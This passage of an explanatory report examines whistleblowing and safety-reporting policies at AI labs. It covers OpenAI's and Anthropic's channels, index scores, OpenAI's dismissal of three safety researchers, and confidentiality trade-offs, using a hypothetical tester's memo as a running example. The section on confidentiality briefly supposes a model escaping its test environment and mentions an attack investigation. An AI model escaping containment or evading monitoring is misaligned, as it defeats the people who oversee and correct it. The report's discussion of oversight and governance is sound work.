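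When AIWI read Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder. Reports about the officer's conduct went to the president, Daniela Amodei, who sat on the board but is also the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. This works if the officer acted alone, but a complaint that the officer broke the RSP because the chief executive wanted a faster launch would go to the chief executive's sister.

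OpenAI's list of people who can receive a misconduct report includes no director. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found no separate process for complaints about senior leaders. Compliance runs the anonymous line, so a complaint about the chief executive would go first to the chief executive's own staff. The events of 2023 showed how awkward that can be. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in a late 2025 survey that the people who handle reports can investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without approval. That power would be valuable, and the policy should describe it for employees who are deciding whether to use the line.

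Anthropic also keeps revising its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. The Future of Life Institute says that version 3.0 retreated from earlier commitments to pause development. Conduct that would have breached the policy in 2025 may comply with it now, so anyone reporting a breach should name the version that applied when the events happened.

### Why OpenAI reviews safety concerns without investigating them

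OpenAI investigates misconduct, but it handles safety concerns through a review that is "not considered a formal investigation". Compliance consults subject-matter experts to determine whether "the right decision makers" are making, or have made, the decision with sufficient information. It can conclude that this is the case, or escalate the concern to senior leadership, an internal safety advisory group, or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

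It makes sense to treat the two kinds of concern differently, because interviews can't settle whether Larkfield's three log failures are a warning or a quirk. But that difference doesn't explain why the safety review lacks other protections. The two-day acknowledgment, the 30-day update and the check for conflicts of interest appear only in the policy's section on misconduct. For a safety concern, Compliance promises only to follow up and say when the review has ended. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI full marks for its deadlines, and AIWI praised them, but they aren't guaranteed for someone reporting a dangerous model.

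The policy also divides breaches of safety rules by intent. It treats an intentional violation of an AI safety policy as misconduct, but lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework, as a safety concern. An employee who finds a skipped test rarely knows whether somebody skipped it on purpose. The policy gives her a reason to make an accusation she can't support, because writing "someone hid this" may lead to an investigation with deadlines, while writing only what she saw may lead to a review without them.

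The policy treats breaking an AI safety law as misconduct even if nobody meant to, and SB 53 penalizes a large developer for breaking its own published framework. The reporter may therefore be able to report the missing test as a possible breach of state law and ask for an investigation on that ground, without guessing at anyone's motives.

### The tester's memo under each policy

Suppose Larkfield had copied OpenAI's policy. The tester has already shown her memo to the vice president, who still plans to launch in May. On April 1 she sends it to Compliance, which reads it with two engineers.

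The vice president has authority over the launch and has read the memo. Compliance could therefore find that the right person made the decision and close the review, without anyone repeating a single trial. The tester would do better to add a paragraph about the decision itself:

> The vice president approved the May launch on March 28. By then nobody had repeated the archiving task on an emptier disk or checked how often customers run it, and the head of safety hadn't seen my memo. I'm asking for a one-week delay so that both checks can be done and the head of safety can read the memo.

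Compliance can check all of this in a morning, and it shows what information the decision lacked and who should have been involved. She has to ask for the delay explicitly, because the policy doesn't delay a launch while a review is open.

If Larkfield had copied Anthropic's policy, her memo would go to the officer who runs Larkfield's safety framework, who would decide whether anyone had breached it. She admits in the memo that she isn't sure the log failures reach any threshold in the framework. If the officer decides they don't, there is no breach to report, even if the behavior is dangerous. She would then need some other policy or a persuasive argument. If she had raised the failures only at a Monday meeting, the officer would have no report to consider.

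The contract manager's invoice fits Anthropic's policy much better. If Larkfield's framework requires ten misuse tests and the testing firm ran four, the framework was breached regardless of what the vice president knew. The contract manager should also say in the first line of his report whether the officer approved the testing, since a report about the officer's own conduct has to go to someone else.

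### What Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published

The Future of Life Institute found no public whistleblowing policy at any of these three companies. Google's code of conduct, which covers DeepMind, lists ways to raise a concern and forbids retaliation against employees and other workers. Google gave further details only in its response to the institute's survey.

Meta publishes its harassment policy but not the whistleblower policy that its code of conduct refers to. It told the institute that it was writing a procedure for reports that the company had broken its AI safety framework or that a model posed a catastrophic danger. These reports would all ultimately go to an internal governance function, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk. If the chief AI officer is responsible for the models, an employee who thinks one of them is unsafe would be reporting to the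 person with the most to lose from a delay.

xAI has said that employees can warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. In the 2025 survey it reported that its internal policy explicitly covered only violations of laws and regulations. By that answer, a tester there with evidence of a lawful but dangerous model would have no policy to cite.

### Scoring the promises

The institute scores each policy on 29 items, from anonymous reporting to protection for people who reveal that a lab deceived its evaluators. It took most of the items from ISO's whistleblowing guideline, the EU Directive and guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce, and added some specific to AI. Each item is worth up to ten points and gets zero if the institute finds no information on it. The earlier scores below come from the winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index.

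| | Winter 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The order of the top three means very little. The institute gave OpenAI zero for letting investigators and an anonymous reporter write to each other, although the policy describes such a system. The overall score is the average of five group averages, so correcting that zero to ten would raise OpenAI from 5.4 to about 5.6, level with Google. But the institute also gave OpenAI ten for having a separate channel for complaints about executives, which AIWI couldn't find. That ten may come from OpenAI's survey answer that employees can report to the board, and removing it would cancel the gain from the correction.

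Google scored 5.6 on the index without publishing a full policy, because the institute also counts what companies say about themselves in the survey. The scores are therefore based on promises, some of which outsiders can't read. No lab earned any points for measuring how well its reporting system works.

AIWI rates only openness, on three levels. AIWI's *AI Companies* sets them out as follows:

- Level 0: the company discloses that it has a policy.
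- Level 1: outsiders can read the policy, including who investigates and how.
- Level 2: the company also publishes results, such as the number of reports, complaints of retaliation, and how many reporters later left.

OpenAI and Anthropic are at Level 1, and no lab has reached Level 2, though Anthropic's policy promises ongoing monitoring and internal and external reviews, which AIWI calls a first among these labs. AIWI also reviewed the content of OpenAI's policy and found that the 2026 version at least partly met eight of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. AIWI still wanted the policy to include a right of appeal, clearer independence from Legal and HR, and a statement on whether employees could enforce its promises in court.

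Employees would learn more from Level 2 figures than from any of these scores. Suppose Larkfield reported that 40 people had used its channel in two years and that 16 of them, or 40 percent, had since left, compared with 20 percent of all staff over the same period. The difference wouldn't prove retaliation, since unhappy people are more likely both to complain and to leave, but an employee thinking of reporting would want to know about it. AIWI quotes one insider who found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures at work. AIWI's anonymous survey can't show how common that feeling is, but a company could find out by surveying its own staff.

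### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026. Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On October 2, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information With Outside Group* (2026) reported that an internal investigation found they had mishandled sensitive information, some of which may have gone to an outside safety organization.

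On October 8 the three posted a letter they had sent to OpenAI's safety leadership. OpenAI responded publicly the next morning, saying in a statement carried by CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) that it had parted ways with them after "a thorough investigation" found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported that OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

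The researchers describe three different conversations, most fully in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they reviewed the Hugging Face attack, and he said that talking to METR was his job. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said or when, and that "nothing was put in writing".

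Balesni said he had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote in his letter that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He wrote that he was working with other companies to preserve the ability to monitor AI, and that he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He called the stated reason a pretext and invited OpenAI to put any specific concerns in writing.

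Wang wrote that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and couldn't get the IT department to remove that access afterward. By her account, her case had nothing to do with METR.

OpenAI told NPR that all three researchers had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The day before the letter appeared, an unnamed research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations to keep working with outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor models, and support open discussion between its own safety researchers and outside ones. The leader also wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

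These accounts are more compatible than they seem. An employee can break a rule on confidential information and also annoy managers by talking to outsiders, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people it finds difficult. The memo shows that OpenAI was willing to endorse the recommendations, but it doesn't explain why the company fired the people who made them.

Existing records could narrow the dispute. Server logs should show whether anyone opened the executive's emails after Wang's work no longer required it, and an old IT request would support her claim that she tried to give up the access. METR should have its own copies of Korbak's messages, though it declined to comment on the firings. Those messages would need to be compared with whatever terms OpenAI had set for the review. Balesni's case depends on what he sent and whether OpenAI had told him that it was sensitive.

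Pretext is harder to establish than any of these facts. The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees after similar lapses. That evidence would support Wang's account if a dozen employees had kept access to an inbox they no longer needed and only she lost her job, and the company's account if OpenAI had fired a salesperson for the same thing the year before.

The *Raising Concerns Policy* doesn't settle the dispute. It lists improper system access and unauthorized disclosure to third parties as misconduct. It guarantees that employees can go to outside authorities, but defines these as government bodies, which excludes METR, a nonprofit. In July, the Future of Life Institute had given OpenAI zero for protecting people who report AI risks to outside safety bodies, and Anthropic ten. But a disclosure that OpenAI had assigned someone to make was hardly unauthorized, so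 much depends on the scope of that assignment.

Even if OpenAI is right about every violation, the way it explained the investigation's findings causes a problem for everyone who still works there, because its safety researchers need to know what they must not do. Wang wrote that employees would conclude that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next. A company has good reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal, including the privacy of the people involved and the risk of a lawsuit, but it can still give each dismissed employee a private letter that states the rule, the act and the date, and tell the remaining staff which kinds of disclosure crossed the line.

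Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. The company hadn't done so by November, when it named METR as one of the four organizations that would work on its premises. That is some evidence of its commitment to outside evaluation, but it doesn't show why the three researchers lost their jobs.

### Earlier disputes

In a similar case in 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on AI safety, and Pavel Izmailov, who had also spent time on the safety team. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI fired them over alleged leaks, though it wasn't clear what either had leaked.

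Aschenbrenner later said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that the supposed leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comment after checking it for sensitive material. He also said that OpenAI had earlier given him a warning for sending directors a memo that criticized its security. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure. His account closely resembles Balesni's, but the resemblance doesn't establish that either man is right about what was sensitive.

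In January 2026 OpenAI fired an executive, Ryan Beiermeister, who had opposed its plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT. The company accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false", as quoted in KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. The timing alone doesn't show whether her objection led to her dismissal.

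The Future of Life Institute lists disputes at other companies too. A DeepMind engineer has told a British employment tribunal that Google unfairly dismissed him after he protested its military AI work for Israel. Google disputes his account. Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that stops a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir about the company. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach.

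### Should an employee report inside first?

AIWI advises employees to see an independent lawyer before they raise a high-stakes concern internally. It cites an SEC figure that 95 percent of documented retaliation cases involved people who had first reported inside their companies. Most people report internally first, however, so they would account for most retaliation cases even if reporting internally were as safe as going straight to the government.

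AIWI also cites a figure of 75 percent for the share of successful SEC whistleblowers who had tried internal channels first. If that share held for everyone who reports, people who started inside would be

(95 / 75) / (5 / 25) = 6.3

times as likely to suffer retaliation. If the true share were 90 percent, the figure would be only 2.1. The two percentages also describe different groups of people, so neither result deserves much confidence. Some difference is likely, because an employer can't easily punish someone whose report it doesn't know about.

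The danger to the public is a reason to report internally. A regulator may take months to understand a test result that a colleague could reproduce the next day. For most risk concerns, a dated internal report is still the quickest way to get the product fixed, and an hour with a lawyer beforehand costs very little.

### Outside help before a regulator

In a 2024 open letter quoted by AIWI, current and former employees of AI companies called for a verifiably anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators, and an independent organization with relevant expertise. This process would stop a single executive from suppressing a warning, but it would also spread sensitive information to several organizations before anyone had checked whether the concern was sound.

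AIWI runs a more limited service, Third Opinion, which lets employees anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. Larkfield's tester could ask whether three failures in ten trials of the same task justify a delay, and an expert could answer without knowing which company she works for. But the expert couldn't look at the transcripts, so they couldn't tell her whether she had misread them.

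Embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators working inside a lab with access to its models and staff, could investigate reported concerns. In September 2026 Sam Altman said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. Because embedded assessors are already on site, they can repeat a trial the same week. They also depend less on a manager's goodwill than employees do, though a lab that dislikes their conclusions may not invite them back.

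An agreement with assessors could set out a route with tiers, each with its own time limit and amount of evidence. At Larkfield it might work like this:

1. Any employee may show an assessor test results that fall within the agreed scope, without asking a manager. A specific worry is enough.
2. If the assessor reproduces the problem, or finds that management can't explain it, the assessor tells the head of safety, who has five working days to respond.
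3. If there is no adequate response and the possible harm is serious, the assessor goes to the board's safety committee, with the evidence and management's answer attached.
4. If the directors don't act, or harm is imminent, the assessor may inform the regulator and tell the company that it has done so.

The evidence required increases as the concern moves outward, much as in Painter's proposal for lawyers, but a poor response also moves it to the next tier. The last step is the one a lab would resist, but without it, assessors who found something frightening could only write to the people who had already ignored it. Assessors should also be able to skip a tier when the complaint is about the person there.

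This arrangement doesn't replace an employee's right to go to the authorities. If it did, a company could delay a warning by sending it through four tiers. A tester who shows her transcripts to an assessor also needs the same protection from retaliation as one who writes to Compliance, but OpenAI's policy doesn't clearly give her that protection.

### The companies' case for confidentiality

When OpenAI published the new policy, it distinguished between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets (OpenAI, 2026). Its confidentiality agreements forbid current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except where the law protects the disclosure. OpenAI says it has to be strict because its technology matters to national security.

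The argument for confidentiality is strong for some kinds of information. A report explaining exactly how a model escaped its test environment could help someone repeat the escape. A description of a training method could save a rival months of work, and stolen model weights can't be taken back. A lab that expects every document it shows METR to end up online will show METR fewer documents, so outside evaluation depends partly on confidentiality.

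The trade-secret argument for confidentiality is much weaker for the information that most safety reports need. The tester's memo gives a build number, a task, a failure rate and a possible cause. An outsider could learn from the memo that Larkfield's log is unreliable, which would embarrass the company but wouldn't help anyone copy the model. Trade secrets seldom include whether a lab ran a required test, how often the model failed or who approved the launch.

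The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets, although Anthropic endorsed SB 53. When AIWI asked labs to publish their reporting policies, one company, which AIWI didn't name, sent it a cease-and-desist letter. AIWI argues that such policies describe procedures and give competitors nothing to copy. OpenAI and Anthropic have now published theirs.

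Before an outside review begins, a lab can list what staff may share, what they may share only with approval, and what they may not share, so that they don't have to guess what is secret. It can also name one person to rule on doubtful documents within a day and keep a copy of each ruling. In their letter, the three researchers say that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing materials. A written ruling on each document would show whether he had followed the rules.
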